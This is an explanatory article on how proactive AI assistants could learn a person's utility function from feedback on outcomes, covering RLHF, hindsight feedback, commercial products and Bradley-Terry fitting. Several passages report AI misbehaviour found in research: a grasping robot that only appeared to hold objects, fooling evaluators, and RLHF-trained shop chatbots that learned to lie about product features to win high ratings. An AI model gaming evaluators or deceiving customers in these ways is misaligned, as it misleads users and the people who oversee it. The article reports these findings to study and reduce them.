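# Learning a utility function from outcome feedback so that an AI system proposes goals people want

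## What a system needs in order to propose goals

Most software works towards goals that a person has already chosen. An AI system proposes a goal when it suggests a result that nobody has asked it for, and waits for the person to accept, change or refuse the suggestion before it acts. A goal is any result the system could pursue, such as a cheaper internet contract, a dental check-up or longer opening hours at a library the person manages. To suggest good goals, the system needs an estimate of how much the person values the outcome each goal would have. It can learn that estimate from the person's reactions to the outcomes of earlier goals. The approach draws on decision theory, research into adaptive software and the methods used to train chatbots.

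### Carrying out a goal and proposing one

Someone who asks an assistant to find her a cheaper internet provider has already made most of the value judgment herself, by deciding that a lower bill is worth some trouble. The assistant still has to work out how to do it, and it needs some sense of what she wouldn't accept along the way, since no instruction lists everything. But it doesn't have to judge whether she would prefer a lower bill or a month without the hassle of switching.

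A system that proposes goals cannot leave that open. It could suggest hundreds of things on any morning. Nearly all would be feasible, but almost none would interest her. Being good at carrying them out does not help the system choose among them.

Suppose Dana works from home, and her AI assistant, which can read her email, finds a notice that her internet bill is about to rise. The assistant could propose switching to another provider or asking the current one for a discount. Each goal has several possible outcomes. An outcome is the state of the world after the system has pursued a goal, whether or not the system achieved it. For example, the assistant might succeed in switching Dana to a cheaper provider but leave her worse off because the switch took her offline for a week.

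A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. An outcome model is the system's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it pursues a given goal. The table shows invented numbers for Dana and for Sam, who has the same contract but spends most weeks away. Leaving things as they are has utility 0.

| Goal | Outcome | Probability | Utility for Dana | Utility for Sam |
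|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch provider | Lower bill, no interruption | 0.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch provider | Lower bill after a week offline | 0.2 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch provider | Switch falls through, nothing changes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for a discount | Provider agrees to a smaller saving | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask for a discount | Provider refuses after a long call | 0.3 | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of a goal joins the two estimates. It is the sum, over the goal's possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

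EU(goal) = Σ P(outcome | goal) × U(outcome)

For Dana, switching has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.1 × 0 = 3, and asking for a discount has one of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.9, so the assistant should propose the discount. For Sam, switching comes to 6.6 and the discount to 3.9, so it should propose the switch. The providers, prices and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the assistant could not choose the right goal for each person from a perfect outcome model alone.

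Dana and Sam also rank the five outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how much worse they consider a week offline than the other outcomes, but that difference reverses the choice. The system therefore needs numbers, or at least the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, rather than just a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified the rule in the 1940s by showing that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

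The assistant has no access to Dana's utilities, so it fits an estimate of them, called a learned utility, to her feedback. When she says yes to a proposed switch, she gives immediate feedback, which is based on her guess about how the switch will go. If she says a month after the switch that she would rather have paid more than lost a week's work, that is outcome feedback, a judgement she makes after seeing what the goal led to.

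### The proposal loop

A system that learns in this way goes round a loop of six steps, and each can go wrong in its own manner.

1. The system proposes a goal. Its outcome model or its learned utility may be wrong, or the best goal may never have been among the candidates. It may also propose too often. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, writes as an investor who has tried several of these assistants, and he expects people to turn off one that pesters them or whose suggestions show an unnerving knowledge of their lives.
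2. The person accepts, changes or refuses it. Dana may say yes without reading, or no because she is busy. A refusal also cuts off evidence: if she never switches, nobody finds out how switching would have gone.
3. The system acts. It may simply fail, or it may reach the goal by a route she would have rejected, such as a two-year contract.
4. The system observes the outcome. It sees only what its data sources show. The lower bill arrives by email, whereas the dropped video calls leave no trace there.
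5. The person gives feedback. She may give none, and silence could mean contentment or indifference. She may blame the new provider for an outage that a storm caused.
6. The system updates its learned utility. For this it needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's utilities produce the feedback she gives, mistakes included. If Dana says "fine" when she is mildly annoyed and the system takes the word as praise, each honest reply makes the estimate worse.

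A mistake can also prevent its own correction. An assistant that wrongly concludes that Dana hates changing providers will stop proposing it, and so will collect no evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

### Rewards, policies and learning from people

Much of the relevant research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function sets the reward at each step, and the policy picks an action in each situation. A utility function, as defined above, instead scores the outcome. The reward and utility functions agree when the rewards over a whole course of events add up to the utility of the final outcome. A policy alone is of limited use for proposing goals, because it specifies actions but not the values behind them. A system with a utility function and an outcome model can score a goal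 that nobody has tried.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system's policy to score highly on it. Chatbot developers apply this method to pairs of answers to the same question. Raters usually give their feedback immediately, before anyone has acted on an answer. For example, a rater can prefer one draft of a letter of complaint to another, but the training does not take into account whether the letter would have got anyone's money back.

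Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain people's observed behaviour, without asking them anything. But people do not always act on what they want. Dana may have stayed with an expensive provider for six years because she prizes reliability, or because she never looked at the bill. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the system has to choose between these explanations based on an assumption about how carefully she makes decisions.

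### Where the idea comes from

Programs that learn a utility function from users' choices among their proposals date back to at least 1999, when Gervasio and colleagues presented INCA, a scheduling assistant for accidents with hazardous materials. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes how it worked. INCA generated several candidate response schedules, the user picked one to develop further, and the cycle repeated until a schedule was acceptable. INCA scored schedules with a weighted sum of their attributes and learned the weights from the user's picks, using a variant of the perceptron algorithm. The standard algorithm shifts the weights towards the attributes of the option the user chose and away from those of the option the program had scored higher. Experiments showed that the resulting profiles reflected differences between users. The feedback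 was all immediate, since the user chose among schedules before anyone had followed one.

The paper's larger plan was to bring this kind of learning to Icarus, an architecture for more autonomous agents. Icarus was based on what Shapiro and Gervasio called the separation hypothesis, that a designer should encode the legal options separately from preferences over them. In one experiment, four simulated motorway drivers shared a single set of skills and differed only in their reward functions. A "safe" driver lost reward for short times to impact, a "goldfish" driver, which carried an imaginary fishbowl, lost reward for every manoeuvre, and a "reckless" driver gained reward from near misses. They learned to drive very differently. The reckless driver still could not run into the car in front, because the emergency-brake rule took precedence over anything it had learned.

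Shapiro had also proved that a designer can always align an agent's reward with a user's utility by setting the reward for each situation the agent perceives equal to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation. This works if the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its reward also covers. The designer still has to do the hard part, finding out those expected utilities, which according to the paper can become a very large job. For learning from a passenger who calls out "Slow down!", the paper provides a design and four predictions but no results.

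Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) addressed how an agent should act while it is still unsure of the utility function. Dewey argued that an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximize its reward signal, whatever its designers meant that signal to represent. His alternative, the value learner, holds a pool of possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected utility averaged over the pool. Suppose Dana's assistant is unsure whether her utilities match her column of the table or Sam's. At even odds, switching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6.6 = 4.8, compared with 3.9 for the discount. The discount becomes the better choice once the assistant is more than 75% confident that a week offline would hurt her as much as her column implies. Someone still has to supply the pool and the rule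 for weighing evidence, and feedback could provide some of that evidence.

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind together extended learning from comparisons to harder tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements of which of two clips was better. A person made these judgements in less than an hour, and the program asked about the pairs it was least certain about. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, each clip lasted one or two seconds and the person reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The method reached superhuman results in the driving game Enduro but did not work at all in a couple of other games.

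Two of the failures bear directly on the proposal loop. In one, a robot meant to grasp objects put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. This fooled the evaluators until OpenAI added visual cues for depth. People can judge only what they see, and a clip shows the whole outcome of a backflip but not of a grasp. The other failure occurred when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent kept exploring, and the learned reward overestimated the value of situations that no one had judged. DeepMind found that in one game the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth rather than win or lose the point.

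In all these experiments the evaluator already had the goal in mind. The program had to learn from the comparisons what a backflip looks like, but not whether anybody would want one.

### Assistants that suggest tasks unasked

Companies now sell assistants that make suggestions of their own. OpenAI released an early one, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Pulse, an AI Assistant for daily updates* (2025), it reviews a user's chats, stated preferences and feedback overnight and makes suggestions for the next day, such as dinner ideas or a reminder to buy a birthday present. In May 2026 Catherine Wu, a product executive at Anthropic, called "proactivity" the next major step for AI assistants, NDTV reported. By the end of November OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division AWS all had such a product in use or in preview.

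OpenAI launched its personal agents, called "dots", on 29 September. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of a wider release in December, includes examples in which a dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester agreed. A dot without an assigned task does background research, during which it can read connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

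Meta's Muse came out three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives examples of unprompted help, such as turning a recipe video the user saved into a grocery list and suggesting a menu for a dinner party. Google's Gemini Spark looks for forgotten subscriptions in credit card statements and keeps track of school deadlines, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reports that Google began merging Spark with the main Gemini chat in October.

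Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview from 21 October, sends a morning summary and then checks the user's connected apps every few hours. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) gives the example of finding unpaid invoices and drafting reminders. AWS added a similar preview to its workplace assistant Quick on 30 November. The account of Quick here is second-hand and comes from oaoage's *AWS Quick の先回り機能（Preview）* (2026), on a Japanese site whose articles an AI model writes. In its example, the user has promised someone a proposal, and Quick revises it after new prices come out.

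Nearly all these suggestions help finish something the user has already taken on. An assistant doesn't need a learned utility function to work out that a freelancer wants to send her invoice. It does have to estimate how much a matter deserves attention now, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can misjudge urgency. Meta advertises help with "big audacious goals", but the user shares the goal first and Muse then draws up the plan.

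The companies are most alike in which actions they require users to approve. *Google introduces personalised round-the-clock AI assistant Gemini Spark* (Aryan, 2026) quotes a director of the Gemini app who calls user confirmation of sensitive actions the first line of defence.

| Assistant | What shapes its suggestions | What waits for approval | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dots | Feedback, conversation, connected apps | Every purchase; other actions under built-in rules and the user's own | OpenAI, Engadget |
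| Meta Muse | Memory of what the user has mentioned, with a "forget" command | Emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Meta |
| Gemini Spark | Preferences it picks up with use; apps the user connects | Spending, emails, deletions, use of the browser | Android Authority, Aryan |
| Claude Duet | Account memory; instructions on what to report and how often | Messages, payments, signatures, deletions | Mynavi News |
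| AWS Quick | The user's existing projects and priorities | Sending anything | oaoage |

Mynavi News reports that Duet will not trade securities or move money between financial accounts, even if the user approves.

How the assistants learn is much less clear. OpenAI states on its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that dots learn continuously from feedback and pick up the user's preferences, way of thinking and standard of work. In the December announcement, OpenAI writes that they "learn what matters to you", but does not explain how. Feedback could change the underlying model, add a line to a stored note about the user, or reorder a list of suggestions, and these would generalise to new goals in very different ways. Meta lets people delete things Muse has remembered and opt out of having their interactions train its models, which suggests two separate channels, but it does not disclose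 how Muse uses either one to estimate what a person would like. Google claims that Spark gets better at learning preferences with use, but Android Authority's account describes no mechanism, and oaoage mentions no feedback to Quick.

Neither OpenAI's December announcement nor Meta's describes the assistant asking how an accepted suggestion turned out. The tester who approved the invoice was judging a draft, and could not yet know whether the publication would pay or whether the editor would mind a late bill.

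## Choosing what feedback to collect and when

Ruth manages a small town library, and her AI assistant can read its visitor counts, staff rota and email. In September the assistant proposed keeping the library open until 8 p.m. on Thursdays, and Ruth agreed. By December the library was getting 30 more visits a week, and her staff were working two extra evening shifts a week to cover the longer hours.

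The assistant could learn from her approval of the late opening in September or from her star rating of it in December. It could also ask her to compare the late opening with another scheme, record how she changes the rota, or detect that she has gone back to closing at 5. These kinds of feedback differ in what they reveal about her utility function and in how much of her time they take.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

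Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such reactions as choices from a set of options, some of which may be only implied. They assume that people tend to choose options whose consequences they value more. To interpret a reaction, a system has to work out what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so she presumably prefers the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

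Ruth can accept a proposal with one tap, and the assistant gets an answer to every proposal it makes. But whether she says yes depends on what she expects the proposal to do and how closely she considers it, as well as on what she values. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how software maintainers respond when coding agents submit fixes for slow code, reports that they accepted 84–87% of the fixes from OpenAI's Codex in two kinds of project, but only 56% in projects that implement programming languages. The maintainers of language projects may be stricter, or their problems may be harder. Acceptance does carry some information about the agent, since within one kind of project the rate ranged from 87% for Codex to 9% for Devin, a rival agent.

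Acceptance can also rise because people stop checking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents. Users kept 65.0% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9% where they shared the writing. The researchers could not tell whether the agent's work was better in those sessions or whether users had checked it less closely. A refusal is ambiguous in similar ways, although a system can plan its proposals so that a refusal is informative.

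A rating judges one outcome on its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that such judgements are often binary, like a thumbs-up. Ratings take seconds, and a finer scale can in principle show how much better one outcome is than another. But people can rate an outcome by how it compares with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot this way. If Ruth had expected 50 extra visits a week, she might give 30 a thumbs-down even though she preferred the new hours to the old ones. An assistant that asked in September what she expected could allow for this when she rated the result in December.

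Comparing two finished outcomes avoids that problem, because each serves as the standard for the other. Most people also find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either, as Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, points out. Suppose Ruth has also tried a story hour run by volunteers, which brought 12 extra visits a week and no evening shifts, and she prefers the late opening. If her utility is a weighted sum of visits and shifts, with a weight v for each visit and a cost c for each evening shift, then

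30v − 2c > 12v, so c < 9v.

Nine extra visits please her more than an extra shift bothers her, and her one answer rules out every utility function in which the shift outweighs the visits. It gives no information about features the two outcomes share, so if both schemes cost £200 a month, the assistant learns nothing about how she values money. She also needs to have seen both outcomes to compare them, and she may remember the recent one better.

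Ruth corrects the assistant by changing what it did, for example by limiting the late opening to the first Thursday of the month. The assistant can then learn that she prefers her version and roughly what was wrong with the original. In an illustration by Jeon and colleagues, a person redirects a robot around a rug, but every possible correction ends at the same destination, so the robot learns about the rug and nothing about whether the destination was worth reaching. This is a serious gap for a system that proposes goals, since Ruth may correct the rota for a scheme she would rather not have at all. Corrections also take effort. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of feedback to conversational assistants, often left out the detail a system would need, and several found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. People who work closely with a system still correct it often.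 In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7% of turns.

Ruth undoes work for her own reasons, so this feedback takes no extra time from her. The assistant can infer from it that she disliked the outcome by more than the trouble of reversing it. Suppose the old hours have utility 0 and the trouble of going back to them, with new posters and disappointed regulars, has utility −5. She will go back only if the late opening has a utility below −5, so the assistant cannot conclude that she likes it just because she leaves it in place. Discarding code is much easier than changing the hours back, and the programmers in SWE-chat discarded nearly 30% of what the agents wrote. Undoing can also have an unrelated cause, such as a member of staff falling ill.

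Ruth's choice of reaction is also evidence. If she cancels the scheme when she could have amended it, she probably thinks no amendment would save it.

### Which kind to ask for

Comparisons are the standard choice for training chatbots, but experiments give only weak support for preferring them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly robots learning to walk, run or swim. The researchers fitted a reward function to each kind and trained an agent on the result. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Judgements about features of a situation generally gave the best results, and they still worked well when the researchers added errors. Ruth would be giving this kind of feedback if she said "evening shifts are hard on my staff".

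Metz and colleagues generated all the feedback with a program that had access to the true reward, and they acknowledge that judgements about features would be difficult to collect from people. Their experiment shows how much a system can learn from each kind of feedback when someone gives it competently, but it doesn't measure how tired or confused people become while giving it.

Jeon and colleagues propose letting the system choose which feedback to request. Before each question, it calculates how much it expects the answer to narrow down the possible reward functions, and weighs that against the burden on the person. Suppose Ruth's assistant assigns equal probability to her caring mainly about visits and mainly about her staff's evenings. She would give the late opening a thumbs-up with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Her rating would provide about 0.03 bits of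 information, and one bit would be enough to determine which she cares about more. If the assistant instead asks her to compare the late opening with the story hour, and she would choose the one that fits her priorities 90% of the time, her answer would provide about 0.53 bits. That is roughly 15 times as much, so the comparison is worth requesting even if it takes her ten times as long.

The best kind of feedback to collect changes as the system learns. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations of good behaviour were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

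### Judging before and after the outcome

Much of what Ruth expected in September may have come from the assistant's description of the late opening. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate feedback rewards an AI system for raising people's hopes in this way. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking them to judge.

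In their model a person talks to an AI system and then acts on the conversation. Her utility is the sum of the rewards that follow over some number of steps N, with later rewards counting for less:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is her action, r is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The foresight value and the hindsight value are both expectations of U, and they differ in whose beliefs about the world they use:

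- Foresight value: the expected U according to what the person believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight value: the expected U according to the AI system's outcome model, which the developer can keep separate from the conversation.

The conversation still affects the hindsight value by influencing what the person decides to do, but it no longer affects the estimate of how that decision turns out.

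The researchers' main test, an online shop with a chatbot, illustrates the difference. A customer's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so it is at most 1. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K and she is 95% convinced, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the lie scores higher than the truth under immediate feedback.

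Now suppose an outcome model evaluates the purchase, and it is wrong about the resolution one time in five. The lie's hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so honesty scores higher. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the customer's confidence from 95% to 99%, but it could not raise the outcome model's 20% error rate, because the sales talk is not an input to that model. Errors in the simulation therefore don't necessarily reward deception. But if the model were wrong about this television more than half the time, the lie would score above zero and the chatbot could learn to tell it.

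To collect training data, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and decided what to buy from each. For immediate feedback, it judged which shop had served it better right after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it first simulated what followed, such as whether a purchase had the required feature, and then judged the shops. The researchers trained each chatbot, built on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons.

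In one set of runs, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback scored 0.41 for satisfaction, and average utility was 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large outcome model with the chatbot's own smaller model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, utility was still 0.12. They found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

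They then recruited 200 people for a study with 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 participants used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and 10 used one trained with RLHS. Participants had a requirement to meet and a list of products with hidden features. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

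| Measure | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the RLHF chatbot, which suggests that immediate feedback is more trustworthy when the system has given people accurate information.

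The study has several limits as evidence for learning what people want. An AI model supplied all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues checked it against the majority verdicts of 30 people in each of 10 scenarios and found complete agreement, but ten verdicts is a small sample, and it is easy to judge which of two shops served you better when one of them has lied. The chatbots were small by current standards. The outcome arrived within minutes and concerned a single purchase. The researchers also assigned each participant a requirement, so they knew the true utility in advance. They showed that hindsight feedback tracks a known utility better than immediate feedback does, but did not use it to discover an unknown one.

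Real conversations provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, and the transcripts seldom show what users did next.

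### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

Some questions are still best asked in advance. In September, Ruth can tell the assistant that she has promised her staff no more than two late shifts a week, though she cannot yet know how many people will come on Thursday evenings. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such questions add to feedback given after acting. Its system, PAHF, keeps written notes on each user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user a question. It then acts, and revises its notes if the user objects to the result.

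The researchers simulated 40 people asking a robot to fetch or put away objects and 20 people shopping online. They let each version of the system learn with feedback, then tested it without any. They then changed every user's preferences and repeated both stages. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each version got right.

| Version | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
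|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Adding questions to corrections raised test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions mainly helped during learning, when they spared users many of the mistakes that a system relying on corrections alone had to make before it could learn.

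Once preferences changed in the household tasks, a system that learned only by asking questions did worse than one with no memory. Its outdated notes made each instruction look unambiguous, so it stopped asking. If a user has switched from Coke to Sprite, a system with a note about Coke has no reason to ask which drink they want, and it will learn of the change only when the user complains about getting the wrong one.

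The paper makes this argument mathematically. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes after a change in preferences can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas a system that is corrected and updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. For ambiguous tasks, asking a well-chosen question with four possible answers cuts the bound on expected errors to a quarter of its original value, and a second such question cuts it to a sixteenth.

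These results depend on users pointing out mistakes promptly and giving the right answer in their corrections. Language models or fixed rules supplied the corrections in the experiments, and real people are less diligent. One participant in *Feedback by Design* said they seldom give AI feedback. Every task also began with an instruction. Someone who asked for a drink will notice if the wrong one arrives, but Ruth never asked for late opening and may not think to comment on how it went. An assistant that proposes goals therefore has to schedule a time to ask how they turned out.

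### Outcomes that come late or never appear

The late opening took three months to show results, and by then other things had changed too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that the results of financial, dietary and career advice also come late and depend on many factors, so users may be unable to tell whether the assistant was at fault. People learn well from accurate, timely feedback and poorly when it is noisy or delayed, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). In a survey that paper cites, only 6 of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI told participants how their decisions turned out, so research on outcome feedback is thin even for quick decisions.

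Part of the difficulty goes away if the assistant asks about the outcome rather than the proposal. To answer "Was the late opening a good idea?", Ruth has to work out what caused the extra visits, which might have come from a nearby bookshop closing in October. She can answer "Would you rather have this autumn's visits and shifts or last autumn's?" without knowing the cause, and this is the answer needed to learn the utility function. The cause matters for the outcome model, which can use better evidence than Ruth's impression. If a similar library that kept its old hours gained 18 visits a week over the same period, the late opening probably accounts for about 12 of Ruth's 30 extra weekly visits.

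Keeping the two questions separate matters more when several systems are involved. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants played games with advice from several AI advisors and afterwards said when they thought each had been wrong. Ruth would face the same task if one program had proposed the late opening and another had drawn up the rota. Her answer about which program was at fault should not change the assistant's estimate of how much she values visits.

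The assistant also has to decide how long to wait before asking for feedback. According to the RLHS paper, an evaluator who judges after N steps misses at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest difference that two courses of action could ever make, where γ is the discount factor per step. If Ruth discounts the future by 10% a month, a judgement after one year could miss up to 25% of that difference, and a judgement after two years up to 7%. Someone who cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present would have to wait far longer for the same bound.

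People never see some outcomes. If the assistant proposes a wiring inspection and no fire follows, Ruth won't find out whether there would have been one without the inspection. She also never meets the night-shift nurse who would have used the library on Thursdays if she had known about it. In such cases the assistant can describe simulated outcomes and ask Ruth to compare them, as RLHS does with its evaluators. The assistant then learns how she values the outcomes as described, which may differ from how she would value living with them.

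### A procedure for choosing feedback

Neither RLHS nor PAHF tested outcomes that take months to appear, so the advice here on slow and invisible outcomes rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

1. Before acting, the assistant asks about any preference that could change which goal it proposes, ideally as a choice between clearly different options. It also records what Ruth expects and when the outcome should be visible. It treats her acceptance as permission to act and as only weak evidence of her utility.

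2. If the outcome comes within minutes, as when the assistant reformats the staff rota, it relies mainly on corrections and on whether she undoes the work. It asks for a comparison only when the answer is likely to affect future proposals. If she says nothing, it leaves its estimate almost unchanged, particularly where undoing the work would be a nuisance.

3. If the outcome takes months, the assistant saves a record of how things stood beforehand and sets a date to ask. On that date it shows Ruth the figures for both periods, including costs such as the extra shifts, and asks which she would rather have. It asks separately what she thinks caused the difference and uses that answer only for the outcome model. Early signs, such as the first month's visitor count, also go to the outcome model.

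4. If the outcome will never be visible, the assistant asks her to compare simulated outcomes, which should come from a model that has not seen the assistant's own case for the proposal. It gives these answers less weight than judgements of real outcomes. Where it can, it runs the same simulation for goals whose results do appear, such as the late opening, and compares Ruth's verdict on the simulated autumn with her verdict on the real one.

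## Fitting a utility function to the feedback

Ruth's assistant now has a record of her preferences between outcomes. To propose anything new, it has to turn that record into a rule that scores outcomes she has never seen. It does this in five steps: it describes outcomes by their features, picks a form for the utility function, picks a choice model, fits the utility function to her answers, and tracks how uncertain the fit is.

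### Features and form

A feature is a measurable property of an outcome. Suppose the assistant uses two monthly features, extra visits in hundreds and staff overtime in tens of hours. The outcome (3, 2) is then a month with 300 extra visits and 20 hours of overtime. The fitted utility does not depend on anything the features leave out. If Ruth minds weekend overtime more than weekday overtime, no function of these two numbers can express that.

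The simplest form is a weighted sum:

u(outcome) = w₁ × visits + w₂ × overtime

A linear utility function with only two weights suits a person who answers a few questions a month. But it assigns the same utility to the fourth hundred extra visits as to the first, so a 50% chance of 400 extra visits has the same expected utility as a certain 200. Someone who prefers the certain 200 needs a utility function that flattens out as visits rise.

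In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) represent this attitude to risk as a separate function of the total reward a person collects. In their example, someone chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they already had €1,000 in their wallet. Their method assumes that the system is given the rewards and has to learn only the attitude to risk. Even then, a person's behaviour in one setting is consistent with many different attitudes, so it helps to observe them in several settings. Ruth gave too few answers for her assistant to learn such a function, so it keeps the weighted sum.

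### The choice model

Ruth won't always pick the outcome with the higher utility, especially when two outcomes are nearly as good as each other. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference in utility into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two outcomes have the same utility, she picks each with probability 0.5. She picks the better outcome with probability 0.73 when the utilities differ by 1, 0.88 when they differ by 2, and 0.98 when they differ by 4.

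As Dana and Sam's case showed, the assistant needs the sizes of these gaps. The model has to infer them from many comparisons, because each answer only ranks two outcomes. If Ruth prefers one kind of outcome to another in 88% of comparisons, the model infers a gap of about 2. This treats consistency as strength of preference, which is reasonable when people hesitate over close calls but misleading when they answer carelessly.

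A noise parameter, β, allows for carelessness:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

At β = 0 she answers at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the better outcome. Comparisons alone, however many she makes, determine only the product of β and the utility gap, so developers usually set β to 1 and let the size of the weights account for her actual β.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind Bradley–Terry: preferences are never circular, a single number captures how good each option is, only the difference between two options' numbers affects the choice between them, and each answer is independent of the others. The guide adds that people often violate these assumptions.

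### Updating on one answer

Suppose the assistant has not yet learned anything about how Ruth weighs visits against overtime. It considers two hypotheses about her weights and gives each a probability of 0.5:

- H1, weights (1, −1): 100 extra visits make up for 10 hours of overtime.
- H2, weights (1, −0.2): 100 extra visits make up for 50 hours of overtime.

The system asks Ruth to compare two past months. In March, volunteers ran a book sale that brought 100 extra visits and required no overtime. In May, an exhibition brought 300 extra visits but required 20 hours of overtime. Ruth says she would rather have another month like March.

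| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of March, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of May, (3, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 |
| Probability that she prefers March | σ(0) = 0.50 | σ(−1.6) = 0.168 |
| Probability of the hypothesis before her answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after her answer | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. The assistant multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of Ruth's answer under that hypothesis, which gives 0.25 for H1 and 0.084 for H2. It then divides both products by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

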